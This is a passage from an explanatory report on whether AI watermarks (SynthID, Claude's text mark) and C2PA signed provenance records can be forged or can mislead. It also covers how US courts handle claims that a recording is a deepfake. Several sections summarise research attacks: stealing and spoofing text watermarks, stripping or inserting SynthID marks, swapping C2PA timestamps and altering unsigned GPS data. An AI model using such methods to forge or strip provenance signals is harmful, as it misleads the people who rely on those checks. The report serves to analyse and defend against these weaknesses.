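The experiments on pictures all used research watermarks on the researchers' own computers. For SynthID images, which millions of people can now check, the public evidence is one developer's claim. In the Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed reported that the developer said he had worked out Google's system from 200 Gemini-generated images, without privileged access. He claimed he could strip the watermark from AI images or insert it into other works.

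Google rejected this. A spokesperson said it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", but the word "systematically" leaves open the possibility that it sometimes can. The quoted reply doesn't cover inserting watermarks, which is what matters for genuine photographs.

The developer's own account was also more modest than the headline claim. He said he had never managed to delete the watermark and could only confuse the decoder until it failed. Weatherbed reported no success rate for insertion. She had not tried the tool and said she couldn't vouch for it. She concluded, reasonably for April, that an unskilled person did not yet appear able to add or remove the SynthID mark with a downloaded tool.

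There is reason to doubt that insertion works well. If SynthID ties its marks to the underlying pictures, a pattern learned from one set of images shouldn't be convincing on an unrelated photograph. But this is a design aim, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. Their main goal was to make attacks by outsiders too expensive "at scale". That would help against someone putting false marks on a million photographs, but someone who wants to discredit one incriminating photograph needs to succeed only once, and may be willing to spend a lot of time or money on it.

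Outsiders also have more access to SynthID than they did in October 2025. When Gowal and colleagues wrote their paper that month, only trusted testers could use the detector. It is now public, and other companies also use the watermark. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that the detector would soon work with Apple's models too. Gowal and colleagues had warned that wider access helps attackers, particularly where an outside company can compare the same picture with and without the watermark. Opening the detector clearly helped journalists and the public, but forgers can use it too, although Google can limit how often people query it.

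Any weakness in the marks would be hard to repair. Google can update its SynthID decoder at any time, but the decoder still has to recognise the billions of images marked by earlier encoders. Gowal and colleagues note that one version can therefore inherit a vulnerability from another. A certificate authority can revoke a stolen C2PA signing key, but if somebody learned to forge an old SynthID mark perfectly, Google could stop accepting that version only if it also stopped detecting the genuine AI images that carry it.

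A trivial edit in one of Google's own tools will usually put a real watermark on a genuine photograph. Forging the watermark would therefore mainly be useful to someone who wanted to leave the picture's visible content unchanged, or to avoid a record of the edit in a Google account.

### Forged watermarks in text

A text watermark is carried by the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. In the KGW family of research watermarks, named after its inventors, a secret key and the preceding words determine which candidates are "green" and which are "red", and the model is made more likely to choose green ones. A detector with the key checks whether the text contains more green words than chance would produce. SynthID's text version largely preserves the model's probabilities. It chooses each word through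 a kind of knockout tournament between candidates, in which the key determines the winners.

Nobody can add a watermark to a leaked memo without changing its wording. A forger has to reword the memo or write something new. Forging a text watermark is therefore a good way to blame an AI company for something its model never wrote. It works rather poorly for discrediting a genuine document, because anyone with the original can compare it with the forged version. Published experiments mostly measure whether the detector flags a forged text as watermarked, so a high success rate doesn't mean that genuine documents are in equal danger.

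Jovanović, Staab and Vechev brought the problem to wide attention with *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). By querying a watermarked model, they could forge or remove marks that other researchers had considered safe, with an average success rate above 80% and for less than $50. The result is now mainly of historical interest because both watermarks and attacks have since advanced.

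Later work extended forgery to other kinds of text watermark. *DITTO* (2025) reports that its forged text triggered a SynthID text detector about as often as genuinely watermarked text did. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate against a research scheme called PF-Watermark after training on 100 pairs, without access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works. A baseline trained on 10,000 examples succeeded 6% of the time. The amount of material a forger needs has fallen sharply, as it has with pictures.

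Those success rates can overstate how well an attack works if nobody checks the quality of the forged text. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on several attacks. A KGW detector found a watermark in 98% to 100% of the texts forged by one method. Counting only texts that also met an automatic standard of quality lowered the success rate to between 47% and 64%, which reduces the threat but doesn't remove it. The method also needed to query the watermarked model and see the scores it gave to candidate words, which a company can choose not to reveal.

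The most relevant deployed watermark is Claude's. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of Google's SynthID method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company did this to comply with the EU's AI Act and would soon offer a way for outside programs to check for the mark. The success that *DITTO* reports against SynthID's text method is only an indirect reason for concern about Claude's watermark, because *DITTO* attacked SynthID in a research setting and Claude's version has its own secret key. No published experiment seems to have tested forgery against Claude's live system.

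A genuine document can acquire Claude's watermark without forgery. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If a witness wrote a statement in Arabic and had Claude translate it into English, the English version would test positive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) made a similar point about press releases that people draft themselves and then ask Claude to clean up. Light proofreading will often leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but heavier editing may leave enough. Anthropic says a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

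Accidental matches are a smaller worry. United Nations University points out that far more plausible passages can be written than would fit a particular watermark, so ordinary human writing is unlikely to match one by chance. Short passages give too little evidence either way, and the EU's code of practice exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that models work with).

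### Telling forged text from genuine watermarked text

Forgers learn a watermark from a limited sample, and they may learn it imperfectly. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) bases a statistical test on this. The test assumes that the provider's model produced the marked text, then looks for features that would be unusual if it had. The paper hypothesizes that different methods of forgery leave similar traces because they all share this limitation. If so, a provider could detect forgeries without changing its watermark.

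The test assumes that the secret key has not leaked. A forger with the key could produce text that is almost impossible to distinguish from real watermarked text. The test also predates *DITTO* and *RLSpoofer*, so its results can't show whether newer forgeries still contain the traces. Outsiders don't have the key, so the test could help a person accused by a false reading only if the provider agreed to run it.

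For now, there is little reason to treat a text watermark as proof in a serious dispute. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) assessed two research watermarks and an open implementation of SynthID's text method against US standards for expert evidence, and concluded that watermark evidence is not ready for forensic use.

### What a detection is worth

A detector can have a tiny rate of accidental false alarms and still be weak evidence if people forge marks. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a detector reads a message of 256 bits from a picture and reports a watermark if at least 75% of them, or 192, match the provider's message. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, the average number of matches is 256 × ½ = 128, and the standard deviation is

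√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

A score of 192 is eight standard deviations above the average. Adding up the probabilities of every score from 192 to 256 gives

P(192 or more matches) < 3 × 10⁻¹⁵

or less than 3 in 10¹⁵. A company could check 100 billion unmarked pictures and would almost certainly never see an accidental match.

Gowal and colleagues note that bits from real watermark decoders usually don't behave like fair coins. Suppose the 256 bits came in 64 groups of four, and the bits in each group always matched or failed together. The chance of reaching 192 would then be about 4 in 100,000, still small but more than ten billion times larger than if the bits were independent. Google's preferred method avoids the fair-coin assumption by comparing each picture with a set of unmarked ones, but confirming an error rate of 3 in 10¹⁵ that way would take more than 300 trillion reference pictures. Neither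 calculation covers software faults, such as Gemini mixing up two files, or whatever caused the readings that Full Fact questioned.

More importantly, the calculation covers only accidental false positives, not those a forger causes by copying a mark onto a photograph. The strength of a positive result in a dispute is again the share of AI images that produce one divided by the share of genuine images that do.

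Suppose any AI image in the dispute would have come from a company that marks all its output, and the detector finds 90% of real marks. The forgery rates used here are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. If one disputed genuine image in 1,000 carries a forged mark, the strength is 0.9 / 0.001, so a positive result favours AI origin by 900 to 1. If one in 10 does, the strength is 0.9 / 0.1, or only 9 to 1. The chance of an accidental match is too small to affect either figure.

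That difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a second video and several witnesses have already put the odds at 20 to 1 that a photograph is genuine rather than AI-generated. With the lower forgery rate, a positive result would change the odds to 45 to 1 that it is AI-generated. With the higher rate, the odds would still favor a genuine photograph, by about 2 to 1.

The rate of forged watermarks among disputed pictures matters more than the rate across the whole internet, and it could be far higher. Forgers have no reason to mark ordinary holiday photographs, so they would choose the few pictures that somebody badly wants to discredit. People are also most likely to check those pictures.

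Genuine images that carry a real watermark from AI editing weaken the evidence in the same way. If three in ten disputed genuine pictures carried one, a positive result would favour AI origin by only 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1, even if nobody forged watermarks. Judging by the cases documented so far, real watermarks from editing are probably a more common problem than forged ones.

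## Can signed provenance records mislead about a genuine file?

A watermark shows that a company's AI tools handled a picture, as they do many genuine photographs. A C2PA manifest should be more useful in a dispute, because its signed list of edits can record which program changed what. But manifests can also mislead people, sometimes even when every statement in them is true.

### An accurate record of a trivial edit

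In Microsoft's scenario of the trivially edited photograph, the manifest is accurate. The misleading label, which can discredit genuine evidence, comes from a checker that reads only the watermark. Young and colleagues want checkers to read the manifest too and show its thumbnail of the original, with the edit outlined. If the edit only removed a lamp post at the edge of a street scene, viewers could then see that the people in the middle were already there.

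That display depends on the manifest reaching the viewer, and often it won't. Young and colleagues considered an image generated and signed on secure servers, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint that refer to one another. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various edits and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest whose hash matches. Both require the file to be unchanged since the tool signed it.

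Many disputed pictures have passed through a social network or messaging app that recompresses them. The watermark may well survive this, but the hash will no longer match. In such cases, Young and colleagues would prefer public checkers to show nothing and leave the weaker evidence to forensic investigators. This is better than showing a misleading label, but it won't help the photographer much if another company's checker still reports the watermark. Young and colleagues also want social networks to let users download the complete manifest, and to consider adding their own record when they alter an upload. Both ideas would help if the platforms cooperate.

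Even when the thumbnail appears, it shows only the image someone gave the AI tool, which could have been an unmarked AI image. If a camera signed the original, the chain of records leads back to the camera. Otherwise, the display can show that this edit was trivial, but not that the picture was genuine before it. Young and colleagues also leave for later work any detailed study of how viewers respond. People who read only the headline of a fact-check may not look closely at an outline around a lamp post.

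In another of their scenarios, somebody changes the date in a genuine photograph's unsigned metadata so that a current event seems to be an old one. The checker they propose would ignore unsigned dates, so it wouldn't repeat the false one. Some of the accounts that attacked the Tehran crowd photograph claimed it dated from 2020, and an altered date would have given them false evidence to cite.

### A camera that signed an AI image

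On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera attach a signed manifest to pictures. Its stated aim was to protect people and businesses in the imaging industry from falsification. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw, first obtaining a valid signature for a picture from a camera that had no certificate. In the following weeks, he got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

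Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September 2025 and suspended the service. It called the suspension temporary in a notice that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

The pug image had a real signature from a real Nikon camera, so the flaw helps AI content pass as photography. But Nikon's response also left photographers who had used the feature honestly without signed evidence for their genuine pictures. Nikon emailed the people who had signed up to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. The credentials on their pictures, it wrote, "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon had little choice, since a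 signature alone couldn't show which pictures the camera had really taken.

A revoked certificate doesn't show that a picture is fake, but a person incriminated by the picture could truthfully say that the camera's maker no longer vouches for its record. Nobody seems to have tried this with a news picture. Nikon's service had run for only about a week before the company confirmed the flaw, so few important photographs can have been affected. If somebody found a similar flaw in a camera that news agencies had used for five years, the revocation could affect a large part of their archives.

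The revocation also did less than it should have to stop the fake. PetaPixel reported that the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. With that check turned on, Horshack's images failed. So an ordinary user could still see a valid signature on the flying pug while Nikon was telling honest photographers not to rely on theirs. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change its default. He didn't blame Nikon, which he thought had done everything it could.

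Young and colleagues considered phones easier to secure than personal computers, because a phone's operating system can detect whether the owner has taken control of it. But Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, presented an AI-made image that a public checker accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app holds the highest security rating C2PA currently gives. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have replied publicly.

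### Weaknesses in the standard

Some of these problems are not limited to one camera. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics site Hacker Factor, had published criticism of C2PA in 2024.

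Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it meets none of them. C2PA claims only two of these in its specifications: a checker can detect tampering with the signed record, and can detect changes to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the camera and the checker should agree on the time of signing, different checkers should reach the same verdict, and a checker should notice a change anywhere in the file.

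These findings are less serious than they may seem. The researchers accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, so a stranger can't alter a signed photograph and keep the signature valid. C2PA claims only two of the five goals, and those fail mainly because a checker may keep trusting a signing key after an attacker has taken control of it. An accused person can easily say "the standard is broken" to dismiss a genuine signed photograph, but whether that objection is fair depends on which weakness could have affected that particular file.

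C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. A program that does check has to ask the certificate authority about the specific certificate, because the standard forbids downloading a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a list would be better for privacy too, presumably because a query reveals to the authority which certificate somebody is looking at.

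According to an April 2026 paper, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. In the same paper, Adobe's checker reports the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, another certified checker reports it as invalid, and neither mentions the revocation. This weakness mostly helps fakes. C2PA recommends that a manifest include evidence that its certificate was valid at the time of signing, but that wouldn't have helped here, because Nikon had not yet revoked the certificate when Horshack used it.

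A manifest can include a timestamp from an outside authority as evidence of when the signature existed. The timestamp is tied to the signature, but nothing in the signed record refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that somebody could therefore replace it without detection. They did this to one image, and the checkers displayed the new date without a warning that it might not be the original.

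An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement timestamp should make a file look newer than it is. If a genuine photograph's record dates its signing to a week after the event, the photograph is easier to dismiss as a fabrication made after the news broke. A timestamp can also make a file look older than it is. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) shows an obviously altered picture that displays winning lottery numbers and has a validated timestamp from hours before the draw.

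C2PA lets the signing device leave parts of a file out of the hash, so that a photographer can later remove a location for privacy without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores its GPS data in such a part. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of the phone's pictures, and a certified checker displayed the false location without a warning.

A false location could discredit the picture, though it wouldn't make anyone mistake it for AI output. If a witness says she filmed a shooting in one city and the record attached to her video gives another, many people will conclude that she is lying. Someone could also use the same weakness to link a real picture to an event somewhere else. Golaszewski and colleagues say that additional signatures would let people remove a location without leaving it open to alteration.

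**Expiry.** The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image as part of a C2PA pilot. The image passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. This failure harms only genuine files and accurate records, because a fake usually has its effect within days and the forger doesn't need the signature to last longer.

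In its guidance for version 1.0, C2PA said that programs could keep validating manifests indefinitely, even after the credentials behind them had expired or been revoked. Under that rule, Arizona's manifests would have remained valid, but so would the flying pug's. If a key were stolen on a known date, reliable timestamps could let checkers accept everything signed before the theft. Timestamps couldn't have shown which Nikon pictures were genuine, because the camera had the flaw from the day the service began.

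**Conflicting results.** Golaszewski and colleagues found that one certified checker could report an image as valid while another reported it as invalid, and that results could also differ on whether AI had made it. They attribute these differences to missing information, such as the version of the standard a manifest follows, and to rules that leave too much to each developer. A forger can circulate an unaltered screenshot from the checker that accepts a fake, and an accused person can do the same with the checker that rejects a genuine file.

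Certification ought to prevent such disagreements. Young and colleagues describe C2PA's conformance programme as a transparent, industry-wide assurance process, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relied largely on companies' own reports of compliance, without anyone examining how the products worked or reading their source code. If so, certification may show little more than that a checker's developer says it follows the rules.

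Golaszewski and colleagues ran their main analysis on version 2.2 of the specification and an early version, 0.1, of the conformance programme, so later releases could have fixed some of this. They report that version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also introduced the security levels that certificates now carry, which let a checker treat a signature from a well-protected server differently from one made on a laptop. In January, though, there was still no guidance on how to show users the difference. Buchanan's lottery picture dates from late August, so files still had unprotected stretches months after version 2.4 came out.

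C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply, though its existing documents contain parts of one. In its security guidance, C2PA says the design aims to prevent unauthorised tampering with content and manifests, but concedes that it can't stop anyone from removing a manifest. In a 2025 white paper, published before the analysis appeared, C2PA lists privacy and human rights among the requirements it has to meet. Privacy is a serious consideration because someone photographing police violence may badly need to delete a location before publishing, even if optional revocation checks and unprotected GPS fields look careless to a security researcher. The strongest point against C2PA is that Golaszewski and colleagues proposed ways to protect privacy without accepting these weaknesses.

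They advise against relying on the system yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, call a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. These views are mostly compatible. A photographer loses little by signing, and a valid signature is some evidence in her favour, but a court or newspaper should still find out who signed the file, on what device, and whether anyone has since revoked the certificate.

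### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can have a manifest and a watermark that conflict. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) built such files deliberately. Each was an AI-generated image with an AI watermark in its pixels and a valid manifest that described only an edit in a photo program. A checker that read only one of the two would find either the edit or the sign of AI, but not both.

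The researchers submitted three versions of one AI-generated image to the public Content Credentials Verify site. For the version without a manifest, the site reported no credentials. For the one with an honest manifest, it labelled the image as AI-generated. For the one with the misleading manifest, it presented the image as a human edit and did not mention AI. It did show an unrecognised-signer warning, because the researchers had issued their own certificate. They expect a commercial certificate would have removed the warning, but they didn't test one.

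Nemecek and colleagues say that C2PA permits the omission, since it doesn't require signers to declare that AI made an image. That seems slightly too strong, because C2PA's guidance says a manifest must record whether the program created the content or opened an existing file, and must give a source type for anything it created. The misleading manifests recorded only an edit, so they appear to fall short of that guidance. But a program that followed the guidance could still omit the AI origin of an unlabelled picture it opened, because it may have no way to determine where the picture came from.

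The proposed solution is to compare both signals. Nemecek and colleagues sort files into four states by whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark. They split the state with both signals in two, by whether the manifest discloses that AI made the image. The names below are theirs, and the last column adds some ways a genuine photograph could end up in each state.

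| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Name of the state | Genuine photographs that could land there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | Most of them, since few have either signal |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | One that lost its manifest after an AI edit, or one with a forged watermark |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | One straight from a signing camera |
| Yes, discloses AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | One with a small AI edit that the manifest describes too broadly |
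| Yes, no disclosure | Yes | Authenticated fake | One with an undeclared AI touch-up, or one that had a forged watermark before signing |

To test the comparison, they generated 500 images and gave them Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. The detector counted the watermark as present if it read at least 75% of the bits correctly. One set of images had no watermark or manifest, one had only the watermark, one had the watermark and an honest manifest, and one had the watermark and a misleading manifest. Three more sets repeated the misleading combination after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The joint check put all 3,500 images across the seven sets in the expected state. The worst result for any single image came after cropping, but the detector still read at least 90% of the bits correctly.

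The experiment by Nemecek and colleagues is good evidence that comparing a file's manifest with its watermark is easy, but much weaker evidence about what a contradiction means, because AI had made every image they tested. Whenever the two signals disagreed, the watermark was right and the manifest was misleading, because the researchers had built the files that way. They included no camera photographs or forged watermarks, and they didn't test the combination of a valid manifest and no watermark, which a signed news photograph would normally have. The detector raised no false alarms on the 500 unmarked images, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.6% would still get that result about one time in twenty.

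When a file's manifest and watermark contradict each other outside the laboratory, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The manifest may omit that AI made the picture, which is the only case the term "authenticated fake" fits. The picture may instead be a genuine photograph whose owner used an AI touch-up that the manifest doesn't mention, so both signals are accurate but the manifest is incomplete. The watermark may also be a forgery or a false alarm.

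Suppose, for illustration, that a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures with valid manifests that don't mention AI, and that 100 of them are AI-generated. The detector finds watermarks in 90 of those. Suppose also that 1% of the 9,900 genuine photographs have a detectable watermark from an undeclared touch-up, and that the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. The share of contradictory files that are genuine photographs is then

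(99 + 10) / (99 + 10 + 90) ≈ 55%

If nobody had used an undeclared touch-up, only the false alarms would remain, and the share of genuine photographs would be about 10%. The same contradiction could therefore be strong evidence of a fake in one newsroom but leave the odds roughly even in another. Forged watermarks would raise the share further, and nobody knows how common they are.

The check may also miss a forged watermark added to a photograph that a camera has already signed, which is the case that matters most to an honest photographer. Adding the watermark changes the pixels, so the hash no longer matches and the manifest becomes invalid. The check then finds no contradiction and classifies the file as fragile provenance, in which the watermark is the only evidence left and points to AI. The original file would still pass as authenticated content, but only people who have that file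 could confirm this.

The joint check is currently better at catching AI images passed off as photographs than at protecting photographs from a false AI label. Nemecek and colleagues suggest adding AI detectors as a third source of evidence. That could help with a well-lit portrait, but detectors are prone to false alarms on the smoky, compressed pictures that people argue about most, and their results might support a forged watermark over a true manifest.

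They also suggest that C2PA require editing programs to look for existing watermarks before signing, so that a program can't sign a watermarked AI image without detecting its origin. But if a genuine photograph had a forged watermark, and the program copied the detector's result into the manifest as a fact about the picture's origin, the false attribution would have a valid signature from a reputable company. Recording only that a detector found a particular company's watermark would avoid this, because the statement would be true even if the watermark was forged.

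## How do courts and labelling laws treat false claims of AI origin?

US judges have mostly rejected the argument that a recording might be a deepfake when the person making that argument had no evidence. New York's highest court was more receptive to it in February 2026. Labelling laws help less, because most of them require AI companies to mark their output but do nothing to stop other people from putting a false mark on a real photograph.

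### How a recording becomes evidence

Before a jury in a US federal court sees a video, the party offering it (the proponent) has to authenticate it by producing evidence that it is what the proponent says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence "to support a finding" that it is. A witness who was there can confirm that the video shows what happened, or a technician can explain how the camera system works. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

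The jury normally decides whether the video is genuine. Under Rule 104(b), the judge lets the jury see it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. For most other questions of admissibility, Rule 104(a) requires the judge to be personally persuaded that a fact is more likely true than not. Suppose a judge thinks a video is 40% likely to be genuine but accepts that reasonable people could put the figure above 50%. The jury would see the video under Rule 104(b) but not under Rule 104(a).

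The low standard makes it hard to keep a genuine recording out of court by calling it AI-generated, although a party who fails can repeat the argument to the jury. The low standard also lets in fakes. Daniel Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, feared that a court might admit a deepfake under the "mild standards" of Rule 901 and that jurors might then believe it.

### The first deepfake defences

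The best-known attempt to dismiss recordings as possible deepfakes came in Huang v. Tesla, a California lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018 with Autopilot on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his recorded statements about Autopilot. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers objected that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. They did not show that any of the recordings was fake.

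Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling" in a tentative ruling and ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. She pointed out that Tesla's reasoning would let a famous person say anything in public and later disown it. Tesla settled the case in 2024, so no jury considered the recordings.

Lawyers for two men charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, also suggested that AI could have created or altered video evidence. Both were convicted. But hundreds of people filmed the attack, and Reffitt's son testified against him, so his conviction is weak evidence of how a court would treat the same argument about a single uncorroborated recording.

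### Rulings in 2026

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected a new group of deepfake disputes for its May meeting. In one of them, the Iowa sexual abuse case State v. Amyda, the defendant argued that a video of the abuse may have been a deepfake but pointed to nothing in the record to support this. The appeal court upheld the decision to admit the video. It treated the deepfake theory as a question of how much weight the video deserved, so he could argue at trial that it was fake, and he did.

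A federal judge in California reached a similar result in United States v. Martinez. The defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated or AI-generated, and asked to inspect the original equipment. The judge refused but let him make his arguments to the jury. Capra, who wrote the committee's memo on these cases, thought this less than ideal because a rule on deepfakes should keep unsupported claims away from juries.

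Even a weak claim can be expensive to answer. In DeMissie v. Ford, a man suing over a fight with casino security in Las Vegas said that someone had inserted deepfaked speech into the surveillance footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police department produced a sworn statement from its systems administrator, the casino company produced a report from a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Someone with less money than a casino company, such as a tenant with a phone video of her landlord, may not be able to afford a similar response.

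In Burnley v. Valentin, a federal judge in Virginia held a hearing on whether a recorded phone call was a deepfake, and accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. The recording may have been genuine, but such an identification, though it satisfies Rule 901, is weak evidence of that, since a good voice clone may fool the speaker's friends too.

The New York Court of Appeals took a different approach in Matter of M.S., a family court case involving videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. It held, by four votes to three, that the videos did not meet the standard for authentication. The furniture and other details in the videos matched the real home, but the majority thought this proved little because deepfakes often start from real pictures of real places. The majority also pointed to the technical skills of someone who had custody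 of the videos.

The majority was right about the furniture, because someone with access to the home could have put the real room into a fake, so a match is likely whether or not the video is genuine. But technical skill is common, and having it is very weak evidence that someone fabricated a particular video. Judge Singas, dissenting, called the deepfake defence "patently baseless" and objected that the majority seemed to require expert testimony to rebut it. She cited a 2024 Maryland decision that a proponent "need not rule out all possibilities that are inconsistent with authenticity".

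If the dissenters have read the majority correctly, this ruling is the most useful US precedent so far for someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording. But it doesn't establish that the videos were genuine, and it doesn't bind federal courts.

### When the exhibit really is fake

Judges have to consider claims that evidence is a deepfake, because some are true. In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a flat voice, odd pauses and mouth movements that didn't match the words. She compared the videos with a genuine one of the same woman and concluded that two exhibits were deepfakes. In 2025 she dismissed the plaintiffs' case as a punishment.

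The file's metadata also contradicted the plaintiffs' account of how they made the video. It listed an iPhone 6, but their account required an iPhone 15 or later. A more careful forger would have changed that field. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Capra called the Mendones video one of the worst deepfakes ever, so the case is poor evidence that judges will catch better ones.

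A more serious case barely appeared in court records. A federal judge in Texas told researchers about an informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The researchers don't say whether the informant used AI. The government dropped the case without explanation, and the details came out only when the informant was sentenced in January 2026. Reported rulings therefore undercount fabricated evidence, and they probably undercount false accusations of fabrication too.

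### What Rules 901(c) and 707 would change

Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who challenges an exhibit as a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. Pointing out that deepfakes are easy to make would not be enough. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the exhibit would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, or the jury would not see it. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial, so the other side has time to respond.

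The committee's draft note also covers lawyers who merely encourage jurors to distrust everything. Judges can already exclude demonstrations of fakery that have no connection to the case, as happened in United States v. Peterson, where a defendant wanted to show how easily people can fake text messages. In Lee v. City of Troy, a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". When judges use them, these powers are probably the best existing protection against the liar's dividend at trial.

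Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees came from AI. It would apply when a party offers such output without an expert witness and a court would treat the same conclusion from a person as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the system used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably to the case. The version that Furman reported in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, with exceptions for other convincing proof, such as validation tests.

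Rule 707 would probably cover watermark checkers and AI detectors. An accused person who wanted to show jurors a screenshot of Gemini's result would usually need an expert to explain how often the checker is wrong, and the live service's error rate on disputed photographs is unknown. This requirement would be a valuable protection for genuine evidence.

It might not apply at the first step of Rule 901(c), though. Judges deciding preliminary questions can mostly consider material that the evidence rules would keep from a jury, and the draft doesn't address whether an unexplained detector score is enough to open an inquiry. If it is, a false AI reading could shift the burden to the person with the genuine recording, which a bare denial can't do.

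The judge would then have to decide how much weight to give the reading. In the earlier example, a second video and several witnesses supported the photograph. The judge would still admit it if forged watermarks were common among disputed pictures, but would exclude it if they were rare. The ruling could therefore depend on how common forged watermarks are, which nobody knows.

The law professor Rebecca Delfino persuaded the committee to refer to "generative" AI in the draft, partly so that nobody could challenge a genuine security video as synthetic merely because an AI filter had sharpened it. But some sharpening tools are generative, as the invented face of the pilot in Kuwait shows, so a challenger could truthfully say that generative AI had fabricated part of a sharpened copy. The party offering the evidence would do much better to submit the original, if it still exists.

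### Should the threshold be higher?

Supporters of Rule 901(c) argue that the current test is too weak when there is real evidence that an exhibit is fake. The party offering the exhibit can answer that evidence with a witness who recognises the voice or the room, and the exhibit will usually go to the jury. Delfino (2025) cites legal scholars who consider witness testimony and metadata inadequate against sophisticated deepfakes. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned the committee that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

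According to the committee's note to the draft, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily satisfy the higher standard, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. This reasoning is persuasive for someone identifying a voice, but much less so for the person who held the camera, who could be lying but is unlikely to be mistaken about having filmed the event. Judges who applied the note without that distinction could undervalue photographers' own testimony, which is the best evidence many of them have.

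Capra also argues that judges will be better than jurors at spotting fakes, because they will see more of them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a study that casts doubt on this. The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training gave no advantage. They were too ready to accept fake images and audio, and too ready to dismiss genuine video and text.

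A score below chance may reflect the chosen items as much as the people, since 28 examples could happen to include unusually convincing fakes or odd-looking originals. Participants also had to classify the items without a witness to question or a phone to examine. Still, the results undermine any rule that relies on judges to spot fakes by eye. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier nevertheless want a higher standard. Once a challenger gives a specific reason to suspect AI, they would require the proponent to prove authenticity to the judge. The judge would routinely consider technical tests, the file's history and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive.

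Their trigger, a "specific, articulable basis", sounds easier to meet than the draft's requirement of evidence sufficient to support a finding. That would help people confronted with a skilful fake, who may have little evidence at first. It would also help someone with a false watermark reading, because such a reading is specific.

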